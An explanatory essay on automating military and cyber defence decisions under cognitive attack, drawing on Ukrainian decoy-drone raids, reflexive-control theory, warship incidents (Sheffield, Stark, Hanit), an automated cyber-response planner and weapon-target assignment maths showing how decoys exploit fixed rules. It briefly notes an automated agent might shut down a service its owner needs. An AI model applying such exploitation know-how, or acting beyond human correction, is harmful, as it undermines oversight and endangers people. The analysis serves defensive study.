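# Automating the decision to deploy defences under cognitive attack: speed, exploitable logic and human correction

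## Cognitive attacks and the choice of a defence

A cognitive attack targets a defender's perception or decision-making rather than the defences themselves. The attacker tries to make the defender misread the threat or react too late, and so use the wrong defence or none at all. Air-defence crews, network security teams and governments facing influence campaigns all have to choose among the defences they hold, and can choose badly. Military writers use the term "defence deployment decision" for the choice of which defence to use, against what, and when. One proposed remedy is to let a machine make this decision. A machine decides faster than a person, but an attacker can study the procedure it follows, and the machine's speed leaves people less time to catch its mistakes.

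### Four steps under attack

On the night of 1 to 2 July 2026, Russia launched 570 drones and missiles at Ukraine, with Kyiv as the main target. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 2, 2026* gives the Ukrainian Air Force's count of 496 drones, 46 cruise missiles, 24 ballistic missiles and four Zircon hypersonic missiles. Drones came first, from all directions, and ballistic missiles began to strike the capital in the early hours (Kyiv Independent, 2026).

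*Options to Mitigate Cognitive Threats* (2022), by the American threat intelligence analyst John Chiment, says that to stop any one of these objects a defender must detect the attack, recognise the danger it poses, decide on a course of action and carry it out, in that order and before the attack completes. The sequence resembles the observe-orient-decide-act loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and theorist, which has long been used to explain military decision-making. Chiment adds that an attacker can make every step harder through stealth, speed, deception and saturation (presenting more threats at once than the defence can handle).

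Late detection shortens the decision window, which is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a defence can still work. Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at up to 500 kilometres an hour, according to *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a survey of the strikes by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner. At that speed a drone covers 100 kilometres in twelve minutes. If low flight or a gap in radar coverage hides it until it is 50 kilometres away, the defenders lose six of those minutes.

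Deception mostly affects the next step, characterising the threat. Many of the 496 drones were probably decoys, cheap objects made to pass for real threats. Frontliner puts the decoy share of large raids at 35 to 40 percent, and the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives 38 percent for December 2025. At that rate, some 170 to 200 of the night's drones would have been decoys, though the air force's total does not count them separately. A Gerbera, the most common decoy, costs $2,000 to $3,000, against $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed-136 attack drone. Frontliner reports that Ukrainian air-defence systems cannot distinguish decoys from attack drones. Even published lists classify the Gerbera differently, with the Institute for the Study of War putting it among strike drones and the foundation among decoys. Shooting at a decoy is a false engagement, meaning a defence is used against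 something harmless or friendly, but it counts as a success in the tally of drones shot down.

Ukraine relies on Patriot interceptors against ballistic missiles and Zircons, as Polishchuk (2026) explains in *Why do Russian strikes on Kyiv become harder to intercept?*, while its interceptor drones cannot currently deal with jet-powered models. In a mixed raid, defenders must therefore decide hundreds of times in one night which defence to use against which threat. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, point out that a decision based on a single early look may respond to a situation that has already changed, and that a slower decision may come too late.

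Even a correct decision fails if it takes effect too late or the defender has nothing to fire. Ukrainian forces shot down 476 of the drones and 44 of the 46 cruise missiles, but only four of the 28 ballistic and Zircon missiles. Polishchuk, who manages Eastern Europe research at the conflict monitor ACLED, attributes the gap to a shortage of Patriot missiles. The 31 civilian deaths that ACLED counts in Kyiv are thus no evidence that Russian deception fooled anybody, since a crew can identify a ballistic missile correctly and still have no interceptor to fire at it. The raid does show the number and variety of decisions that a defender now faces in a few hours, and such raids have continued. The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026) that Russia sent four ballistic missiles, 36 cruise missiles and more than 100 drones on 1 December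 2026.

### Cognitive attack, cognitive warfare and reflexive control

Chiment defines cognitive attacks as attacks on the defender's ability to "accurately perceive the battlespace and react appropriately". A successful one may let an attacker beat a better equipped or better positioned defender, because good equipment is of little help to a defender who has been misled into using the wrong piece of it. The definition applies to the moment when a threat is approaching and the defender must choose among several responses, while the attacker tries to induce the wrong choice.

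NATO's term cognitive warfare covers far more than deceiving military operators. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) includes activities that influence, protect or disrupt the cognition of individuals, groups or whole populations to gain an advantage over an adversary. The alliance's Chief Scientist, in NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, adds that such activity need not aim at a specific audience, and that the attacker need not know in advance how behaviour will change. Krewson's *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025) gives the example of insurgents in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province, who between 2019 and 2021 spread fabricated footage and false claims of captured territory so that towns would empty before the fighters arrived. They deceived the inhabitants, and the effects built up over months.

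Krewson, who designed NATO's concept, also uses the phrase "cognitive attacks", but applies it to orchestrated information activities that manipulate perceptions, beliefs and behaviour with hostile intent. A decoy drone fits Chiment's definition well but Krewson's only loosely. The two senses overlap on one point, since Krewson and the Chief Scientist's report both count machine cognition among the possible targets.

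Recent American writing has moved partway back to the narrow sense. Davitch (2026), in *Building the Mental Golden Dome*, defines defensive cognitive warfare as protecting friendly forces from attempts to distort perception, disorient judgement and degrade decision-making, and complains that US joint doctrine does not define the defensive side. Davitch proposes testing this defence by feeding a unit false information, spoofed communications or faked orders and seeing whether it can still take a target from detection to engagement without critical errors or excessive delay. That is close to Chiment's four steps, although Davitch's remedies, mostly training and doctrine, are for human minds.

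Soviet theorists had worked on the same problem from the attacker's side since the early 1960s, under the name reflexive control. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, defines it as conveying specially prepared information to an opponent so that the opponent voluntarily makes the decision the initiator wanted. A Soviet formulation of 1974, which Thomas (2019) quotes in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, describes giving the enemy reasons from which it can logically infer a decision the first side has already chosen.

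Thomas illustrates this with the standoff at the Russian parliament building in October 1993. The security services let protesters overrun a police communications post, then staged and broadcast a conversation between two officers about an imminent assault and orders to capture the parliament's speaker, dead if necessary. Within minutes, the speaker and a fellow leader came out on the balcony and told the crowd to seize the television station, which gave President Yeltsin grounds to act against them. By Thomas's account, the two men had responded sensibly to false information.

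The theory treats the opponent's judgement as a filter of concepts, knowledge and experience that separates true data from false, and it directs the attacker to the filter's weakest link. The Soviet general M. D. Ionov listed several methods, including influencing the enemy's "decision-making algorithm" and altering the time the enemy has to decide. Ionov had commanders in mind, but both methods apply to software with little change. In 1995 another officer, S. Leonenko, thought that computers' speed and accuracy can expose a deception that a person would miss, but that their lack of human intuition may make them easier to mislead once the false data looks right.

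Leonenko also graded opponents by how deeply each one models the other. A side that ignores its opponent's behaviour has degree zero, a side that models an opponent who is not modelling it back has degree one, a side that allows for being modelled has degree two, and so on. A fixed firing rule ranks near the bottom of this scale because it responds to sensor readings without modelling why the attacker produced them. An attacker who has worked out the rule needs only the first degree to exploit it, whereas an experienced commander may at least suspect a trick. F. Chausov, a Russian naval officer, measured the risk of reflexive control by comparing the result a force can guarantee whatever the enemy does with the result it expects if the enemy reacts as planned. A defender who always reacts in the same way lowers the attacker's risk by making the expected result much more reliable.

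### Six ways to protect the decision

Chiment wrote for *Divergent Options*, a national security journal whose *Call for Papers* (2021) asked for articles of no more than 1,000 words on cognitive threats, so the argument is brief. The article sets out six things a defender might do, each with a gain and a risk.

| Option | Stated gain | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect more intelligence and surveillance data | Earlier detection, hence more choices later | Cost; friction with other powers and the public; too much data to analyse |
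| 2. Add capacity to analyse it | Fewer mischaracterised threats; analysts share the load | Cost; attackers can target the analysis as well |
| 3. Automate defence deployment decisions | Speed; less load on people; planning without stress | Exploitable flaws; less chance to correct wrong decisions |
| 4. Authorise more people to decide | Fewer rushed judgements; decision-makers share the load | A larger attack surface (more points at which an attacker can influence the system); leaks; delays |
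| 5. Train decision-makers to bear higher loads | Little new investment | Attackers can raise the load again; burnout |
| 6. Put better defences in place beforehand | Protection even from undetected attacks; deterrence | Cost and upkeep; adversaries can observe and plan around them |

Chiment notes that automation and prepositioned defences are both ways of trying to settle the decision before an attacker can influence the people who would otherwise make it. The other options do not do this. With automation, the software designer makes the decision, perhaps years before the operations room would have.

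Chiment argues that automating the decision to deploy defences has three benefits. The system acts quickly, which may make up for time lost to late detection or an initial mischaracterisation. It relieves the people on duty of some of the mental load. And its designers can work through complicated contingencies without the pressure of an attack. Speed can compensate for late detection because minutes saved in deciding can replace minutes lost in detecting. The claim about mischaracterisation is weaker, because the time saved helps only if the designers have built in a second look at doubtful objects. A machine that receives the label "missile" for a decoy, and cannot question the label, responds to the wrong threat sooner than a person would.

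Chiment sets two risks against these gains. The first is that automated systems may contain logical flaws that an attacker can target, much as attackers already target human decision-making. A repeatable way of making such a system choose wrongly is usually called an exploit. Repeatability should worry the defender because copies of the same software generally respond identically to the same input, whereas two crews may react differently to the same trick. Like the designers, the attacker can plan calmly, studying a captured or purchased system or watching how it behaves for as long as it stays in service unchanged. The second risk is that greater speed limits the defender's opportunities to notice and correct an inappropriate decision.

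Chiment supports the argument with an endnote citing a laboratory study by Eykholt and colleagues, in which altered stop signs misled an image classifier. The study is relevant to exploitable flaws but not to whether people can correct a fast system in time. Its classifier also identified road signs, which is a very different task from choosing a defence.

Chiment recommends none of the six options, and says that no defender can fully avoid risk to the decision process. The paper is an argument and includes no tests. Whether automation is worth having depends on how much time it saves, how often its flaws can be exploited and how many errors a human supervisor would catch, but the paper contains no estimates of these quantities.

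### What the machine decides by, and who can stop it

Automated decisions can rely on several mechanisms. A system's decision logic is the set of rules, thresholds or learned models it uses to choose a defence, and the kind of logic determines what an attacker has to do.

In a system with fixed rules, engineers write down the conditions for deploying a defence. A simple air-defence rule might order an engagement when an object flies above a certain speed, below a certain height and towards a protected site. Engineers can read and check such a rule, but so can an attacker who obtains it, and one who doesn't may still infer the thresholds from the system's reactions.

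Developers train a learned classifier on many labelled examples instead of writing conditions of this sort. The classifier then assigns a label or a score to each new input, for example to distinguish a drone from a bird or a malicious file from a harmless one. A simple threshold often turns the score into an action, so a single product can contain both kinds of logic. An attacker looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which may look normal to a person.

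Agents choose actions over a series of steps. An agent defending a computer network might watch traffic, isolate a suspicious machine, observe the result and then restore the machine or isolate another. Its policy, the rule for picking an action in each situation, may come from training by trial and error or from a general-purpose language model following instructions. The attacker can shape the situation over time, and the defence itself may cause harm, as when an agent shuts down a service that its owner needs.

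Any of the three can run under close human control or almost none. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator is inattentive or overloaded and does nothing, the threat gets through in the first arrangement, while the system's mistake goes uncorrected in the second.

Systems can also mix the two from one step to the next. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose that machines observe, orient and act at their own pace within limits set by people, who would supervise most of the decision cycle rather than take part in it. They keep the decision to use force in human hands, and call handing it to a machine an unacceptable exchange of accountability for speed. Chiment's option automates the decision step, which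 they reserve for people. Murray and colleagues' objection concerns who answers for the use of force, and would apply even if the machine never erred. Chiment's objection concerns whether anyone can correct a wrong decision, which depends partly on time. A right to stop the machine is of little use if the time to decide runs out before a person can notice the error, understand it and intervene.

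## How much time automation saves

A machine can save only the time that people would otherwise spend deciding, so the saving is limited by how much time they have. For a warship, that depends mostly on geometry. A sea-skimming missile stays below the ship's radar horizon until it is close, and a few assumptions about heights and speeds are enough to estimate how many seconds remain.

### The window for a sea-skimming missile

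Radar waves bend slightly downwards as they travel through air, and engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, the radar horizon is then about

horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) = 27.6 km. Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at a distance of 10 km, using an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The interceptor needs ten seconds to get there, so it must leave ten seconds before the missile arrives at that point. The decision window is whatever is left:

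window = (horizon − intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − intercept distance ÷ interceptor speed.

A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of the French Exocet, takes 59 seconds to cover the 17.6 km from the horizon to the intercept point, which leaves about 49 seconds for the decision. At 900 metres per second, a missile covers the same distance in under 20 seconds and leaves less than ten seconds to decide. Other assumptions change these times considerably.

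| Radar height | Intercept distance | Window, missile at 300 m/s | Window, missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 km | 49 s | just under 10 s |
| 20 m | 5 km | 70 s | 20 s |
| 30 m | 10 km | 63 s | 14 s |
| 3,000 m (aircraft) | 10 km | about 12 min | 4 min |

A person who takes 15 seconds to check a track and approve a defensive launch uses less than a third of the 49-second window but overruns the ten-second one. Automation therefore matters much more against the fast missile. It can save at most the time people would have taken, which is only seconds here, whereas a radar aircraft can add minutes. The figures for the aircraft apply only if the attacker launches from beyond its horizon, about 235 km away. If the attacker launches from closer, the window starts at the launch, although the aircraft may already have been tracking the attacker for some time.

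The formula omits many factors that shorten the window. A radar normally needs several sweeps to confirm a track, and waves on the sea produce false echoes at the heights where these missiles fly. Interceptors take time to leave the launcher and accelerate, and they sometimes miss. The defender may also face several missiles at once, or have to rule out a friendly aircraft. Other omitted factors can lengthen the window. The missile's own radar may reveal its approach, another ship may pass on a warning, and some weather conditions carry radar waves well past the normal horizon. The figure of 49 seconds is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

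### What the automatic modes do

The Phalanx, a radar-controlled Gatling gun on many warships, works at the end of this window. It fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses that mile in a little over five seconds, long enough for the gun to fire about 270 rounds. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second crosses it in less than two seconds. If a person took three seconds to approve the shot, the gun would lose more than half its firing time in the slower case and all of it in the faster one.

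In automatic mode, the Phalanx searches for targets, tracks them and opens fire by itself. In manual mode, it doesn't fire until the crew acts, but it should still warn them. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that one gun in manual mode "would not have fired, but it should have provided alarms".

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, controls interceptors with a much longer range. Its crews can enter rules in advance that describe a threat by features such as speed, height and direction. They also choose whether the system fires on a matching track automatically or prepares the engagement and waits for approval. Patriot, a land-based system, offers a similar choice. Its software classifies and ranks tracks, and in automatic mode it launches unless an operator intervenes. This arrangement came under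 scrutiny after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

With all of these systems, people make part of the decision beforehand by choosing the mode. Automation saves seconds during an attack only if the crew has already switched on the automatic mode, and crews have reasons to leave it off.

### Sheffield, Stark and Hanit

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a British task force and hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, killing 20 of its crew. Beedall's *Peace and the Royal Navy* summarises the board of inquiry's report. The ship's anti-air warfare officer had left the operations room for a coffee, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. A nearby ship, HMS Glasgow, detected the approaching aircraft, but the officer on watch in Sheffield did not react. Officers on the bridge saw the missiles coming and failed to warn the rest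 of the ship. Nobody launched chaff, the clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar, and some of the ship's weapons were unloaded and had no crew.

The board thought that the right reactions, taken quickly, might have frustrated the attack. So Sheffield's crew failed partly because they were slow, but mainly because nobody made a decision at all. They could not have relied on an automatic gun like the Phalanx, because the British ships had none. Beedall also notes that the task force had no airborne early warning aircraft, which by the estimate above could have given the defenders more time than any automatic weapon.

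On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had plenty of warning, as an American radar plane had been reporting the fighter's position for about an hour. The chronology below comes mainly from the formal investigation, in the version the U.S. Navy (2018) released.

| Local time | Event |
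|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar picks up the fighter, about 70 nautical miles away |
| 21:03 | At 43 nautical miles, a radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning; the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles; nobody in the operations room notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile; the tactical action officer notices the turn |
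| 21:08 | The pilot fires the second missile; the crew radios two warnings and starts arming the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had eleven minutes from first radar contact to impact, about four from the turn and about two from the first launch. The pilot fired from 22.5 nautical miles (42 km). By the formula above, a defender who saw that launch would have had about 95 seconds to order an intercept at 10 km. Stark's officers spent most of the available time assuming the fighter would fly past. They had some reason to, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, because Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day and Iraq was practically an ally.

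The crew were slow to recognise the threat and fired nothing, but the ship was also unready. The Navy's investigators found that the Phalanx was in stand-by for the whole attack. Its operator had left the operations room at 20:50, and the weapons control officer's console was unstaffed. When an ensign went to take it over, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair. The electronic-warfare operator had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him.

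Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the Phalanx was normally in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said there had been no time to switch it over. Investigators found that the gun was in stand-by, which is less favourable to Brindel because it was not even in manual mode. But his reason for avoiding automatic mode was sensible in a gulf full of civilian and friendly traffic.

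Whether the gun would have saved the ship is uncertain. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it on automatic and turned the ship broadside. But the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire and may have passed through its blind zone. The gun had also failed one of its tests intermittently before the patrol and was overdue for a calibration firing. The Navy was more confident about the combat system as a whole, concluding in its report that the system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

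Three days earlier, the crew of another American ship, the destroyer Coontz, had readied its defences without a machine making the decisions. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Iraqi pilot never turned towards the ship, and the crew had finished preparing while the aircraft was still well outside the range at which Stark's attacker later fired.

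The attack on INS Hanit is the clearest case of a defence that someone had switched off. On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah hit the Israeli warship off Beirut with a C-802 missile and killed four sailors. The Israeli military's inquiry found that an officer had turned off some of the ship's defences about an hour earlier without telling the commander (Greenberg, *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*). Those defences included the Barak anti-missile system, which could reportedly intercept a C-802 (Katz, *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*). An initial inquiry had attributed the switch-off to the presence of Israeli aircraft in the area (Greenberg, *Inquiry*). The navy had also dismissed the idea that Hezbollah had such missiles.

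Israel's navy chief, David Ben-Bashat, argued that the missile would have hit anyway, because two other ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli jets. Their mistake makes it plausible that Hanit's crew or sensors would have misidentified the missile too, but does not prove it. If Ben-Bashat was right, though, the problem was identification, and a faster decision based on the same error would also have been to hold fire.

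Brindel's account and the initial Israeli inquiry both give the risk of hitting a friendly or harmless aircraft as the reason for keeping an automatic defence inactive. This risk discourages crews from using automation, so it saves less time in practice. An attacker benefits from this caution without having to deceive the machine.

### Computer networks

Attackers on a computer network can work at the speed of their software. Defenders may have hours or a fraction of a second to decide, depending on what they are trying to stop, and the physical horizon does not limit that time.

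The time available to repair a newly disclosed software flaw has shrunk rapidly. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, in which a coalition of cybersecurity researchers tracks the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projections put it below an hour before the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028, but they extrapolate from a short and very steep trend.

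An hour spent reviewing a proposed repair would use about four percent of a one-day window, which most organisations could accept, but all of a one-hour window. The clock measures how quickly attackers exploit a published flaw, not how fast an intruder spreads once inside a network or how long a defence takes to contain the intrusion, so it supports automating repair better than it supports automating decisions during an attack.

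The same article makes the more general point that AI tools can cut the time needed to observe and interpret an attack almost to nothing, but if a person still makes the decision, that person's speed limits the whole process. If, for example, analysis takes ten minutes and approval takes two, cutting the analysis to one second reduces the total from twelve minutes to about two, and speeding up the analysis further can't bring it below two. Whether those two minutes matter depends on what the attacker can do in that time.

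### Booker and Musman's planner

In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020), of the American research organisation MITRE, made an early technical case for letting software choose the response. They expected AI-assisted attacks to move too fast for a human in the loop, and sometimes too fast for a human on the loop. They also thought good responses would often be too complicated for a hurried person to work out.

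Their planner treats defence as a partially observable Markov decision problem, a standard way of describing a series of choices by someone who cannot see the true state of the world. The problem specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the possible sensor readings, and the reward for each action in each state. Since the defender does not know which machines the attacker controls, the planner keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it after every sensor reading. It then looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward.

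Booker and Musman illustrate this with a network of four computers. Two are targets, and an attacker has to go through one of the other two to reach them. Each computer is either compromised or clean, which makes 16 possible states. The defender can do nothing, reset one of the two intermediate computers, or reset everything. The defender earns 10 points for each step without a compromised target. Losing a target subtracts 800 points, resetting one computer subtracts 30, and resetting everything subtracts 50.

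If the defender looks only one step ahead, a full reset is worthwhile once the chance of losing a target in that step exceeds 50/800, or about 6 percent. That chance is hard to estimate because the sensors are unreliable. If each of the four sensors wrongly reports a clean computer as compromised 10 percent of the time, a clean network will produce at least one false alarm in 34 percent of steps (1 − 0.9⁴). Resetting the network at every alarm would waste a great deal of effort, but a defender who ignored the alarms would eventually lose a target. The best policy therefore has to weigh sequences of reports, and Booker and Musman found it surprisingly complex even for this tiny network. In some versions, a diagram of the optimal policy had more than 100,000 nodes.

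Real networks are far too large to solve in full, so the planner uses the DESPOT algorithm, which samples a limited number of possible futures, searches the most promising branches and returns the best action found when time runs out. A simulator predicts the consequences of each action. In a more realistic example, an attacker steals a user's password, moves to a file server and alters business files. When the planner could only restore the server, it removed the attacker, who could then come back. When it could also disable the user's account, it did that instead and blocked the attack completely, on the assumption that disabling accounts was not too disruptive.

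Booker and Musman showed that such planning is feasible, but they did not time the planner against human analysts or try it on a live network, and they described the point values in the small example as somewhat arbitrary. The method also needs a model of how the attacker behaves. Their first experiments assumed a greedy attacker who caused damage as soon as possible, and a more patient attacker might do better against the resulting plan. Booker and Musman did not insist on full autonomy, and suggested that automated responses could limit the damage and give people time to work out what was happening.

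Much later research on such agents has also used artificial networks. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) describes the "gyms" in which automated attackers and defenders practise against each other. Some simulate a network in code, while others run virtual machines that behave more like a real network. Training in a simulator is quick, but what an agent learns there may not carry over to a working network.

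### People and machines in the same game

In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had people and automated defenders play the same game on a network of six nodes holding different amounts of data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one node to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The attacker took the data on that node unless the defender was protecting it. The score was the share of data that stayed safe.

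The attacker was a program that learned by trial and error, choosing mostly at random at first and mostly using what it had learned by the end. Eighty software and IT workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played against it. Half saw only the payoffs and results, and the other half also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker. In separate simulations, two programs played the defender. One learned from rewards alone, and the other also used the attacker model.

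The automated defenders finished a 40-round session in less than a tenth of a second. People took an average of 378 seconds with the forecasts and 460 without them, or around nine and twelve seconds a round. The per-round figures are rough averages because Aref and colleagues did not record individual decisions. Nine seconds would use up almost the entire window against the fast missile in the earlier example, though choosing a node on a screen is a different task.

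The machines were far faster than the people but did not clearly protect more data. Players with forecasts protected 85.9 percent of the data and players without them 85.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The automated defenders scored higher than the people in rounds 11 to 20, but lower in the first ten rounds and the last twenty. Aref and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive only, because the gaps were small and the results overlapped widely.

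The overall score is a poor measure of skill, because an attacker could take at most one node per round and even a poor defender kept most of the data. If both sides chose at random, the attacker would find its node unprotected five times in six and each time take a sixth of the data on average, for an expected score of 1 − 5/36, or 86.1 percent. The human averages are very close to that. The players may still have done better than guessing, because the attacker became more selective as the game went on.

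The study found a clearer difference in habits. People tended to return to a node after defending it successfully and to switch after a failure, while the automated defenders showed no comparable pattern. After a success, people chose the same node again in 36 percent of cases with forecasts and 27 percent without. After a failure, they did so in 13 and 8 percent. Random choice would give about 17 percent. Human decisions can therefore be exploitable too, because an attacker who noticed this habit could use it to predict the defender's next move.

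The experiment has serious limits as a test of automation. The participants were not professional network defenders, and they chose which version of the game to join. The programs had only 40 rounds to learn and made many of their early moves at random. Most importantly, the attacker never advanced while the defender was thinking, so the experiment could not measure the benefit of deciding faster. It does suggest that fast decisions are not necessarily better.

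### Delays that faster decisions would not remove

Speed has also mattered less than expected in some recent drone incidents. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act, according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), an article about the planned American missile shield Golden Dome. Software that chose a response in milliseconds would have saved no meaningful time at Langley, because someone would first have had to decide what it was allowed to do about an unidentified drone over American territory, and that had not been settled after 17 nights.

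American warships in the Red Sea did act in time. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the ships defeated hundreds of drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, but with interceptors that cost about a hundred times as much as the drones. Automation might help in such a case by assigning a cheaper weapon, if the ship has one, but choosing the same interceptor more quickly would not reduce the cost.

Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, is harder to classify. An attack drone struck it on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. The drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, and the defenders fired no interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant present this as a failure to tell the two apart. They describe the attack only briefly, to support their argument that Golden Dome's planners have neglected decision-making, so their account does not show how many seconds the defenders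 had or whether more time would have helped.

If identification was the problem, the usefulness of an automatic response would have depended on how it treated aircraft it could not identify. Firing at anything that approached the base might have stopped the attack, but could also have destroyed the friendly drone. If the rule was instead to hold fire whenever a friendly drone was due back, the attacker would have got through, and an enemy who worked out that rule could time further attacks to coincide with returning drones.

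## How fixed decision rules are exploited

The clearest example of a fixed decision rule is threat evaluation and weapon assignment, an air defence procedure that turns the objects on a radar screen into a list of interceptors to launch.

### From radar track to interceptor

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, divide the work into four tasks that repeat in a loop. The system first assesses each track, or object that the sensors follow. One model estimates what the object is, such as a drone, a fighter or a missile. Another estimates its intent from its distance to the defended area, its trajectory and its history. Together they give a probability that the object will strike something the defender wants to protect. Some designs also rely on stored data. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat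 Evaluation* (2009) proposes libraries of threats and weapons, which supply the chance that each weapon destroys each type of target.

The system then applies a threshold. If more objects are approaching than it can engage, it keeps the most dangerous as targets and leaves the rest. Israel's Iron Dome, for instance, predicts where each rocket will land and normally doesn't fire at those heading for open ground. The third task is to assign interceptors to the remaining tracks. The fourth is to check which tracks have survived, and then the loop starts again.

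For the assignment, the standard objective is to minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where j numbers the threats and i numbers the weapons. Vⱼ is the value of threat j, which reflects how important it is to destroy it. The probability that weapon i destroys threat j is pᵢⱼ. The planner chooses xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon i goes to threat j and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol Π means that the terms are multiplied over all weapons, which gives the probability that the threat survives everything fired at it. (A weapon assigned elsewhere contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing.) Multiplying that probability by Vⱼ and adding up the results for all threats, as Σ indicates, gives the expected value of the threats that get through. The formula assumes that each weapon hits or misses independently of the others.

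Finding the best assignment used to be the main difficulty. Pytlak and colleagues write that solving a problem with 200 weapons and 200 targets directly from this formula takes at least tens of minutes, but that newer methods can handle more than 10,000 targets and weapons. Faster solving does not protect the inputs, because an attacker with no access to the software can still change Vⱼ by changing what a track looks like.

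The basic version of the problem also requires every weapon to be assigned to exactly one target, so it gives no value to saving an interceptor for the next raid. Pytlak and colleagues' dynamic version plans several stages ahead, carries out the first stage, and plans again as new targets appear. This helps with a second wave, but only as far ahead as the plan extends.

### Four missiles and four decoys

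Suppose a defender has twelve interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, and follows a rule of firing two at every track in order of arrival. The chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If four missiles arrive, an average of 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 get through, and the defender has four interceptors left.

The attacker now adds four decoys that the sensors cannot tell from missiles, and the eight objects arrive in random order. The twelve interceptors are enough for only the first six tracks. On average, three of those six are missiles, and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 of them get through. No interceptors are left for the last two tracks, one of which is a missile on average. The expected number of missiles that get through is therefore 1.12, seven times as many as before. If all four decoys arrive first, the expected number is 2.08.

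The standard objective does better because it spreads the interceptors. When eight tracks look equally dangerous, it sends two interceptors to each of four tracks and one to each of the other four.

| Attack | Missiles getting through, two interceptors per track | Missiles getting through, standard objective |
|---|---|---|
| 4 missiles | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 4 missiles and 4 decoys in random order | 1.12 | 0.48 |
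| 8 missiles | 2.24 | 0.96 |

Under either rule, adding four decoys increases leakage a little under half as much as adding four missiles. Decoys are therefore the better purchase for the attacker if each costs less than about half as much as a missile. At the prices Frontliner gives, a Gerbera decoy costs 3 to 6 percent as much as a Shahed drone.

The decoys don't have to be convincing. Suppose the system rates each of them as only 5 percent likely to be a missile and reduces Vⱼ to match. A third interceptor against a known missile adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 to the chance of destroying it. A first interceptor against a suspected decoy has a slightly higher chance of destroying a missile, 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The system therefore assigns one interceptor to each decoy and leaves only two for each missile, so that on average 0.16 missiles get through instead of 0.03. This is the right decision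 given the information available, but it still benefits the attacker.

### Wasting the defence

An attacker can exploit fixed decision rules by drawing the defence onto worthless targets, staying below the threshold at which it acts, triggering it so that it is exposed, or causing it to act against its owner or a bystander. All four methods have also worked against human decision-makers.

Russia's drone campaign against Ukraine is the largest current case of decoys being used to waste defences. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 54,538 launches in 2025 and classes about 59 percent as strike drones, which leaves roughly 22,000 decoys. The split is an estimate for the months before September, when Ukrainian officials began publishing approximate numbers of strike drones.

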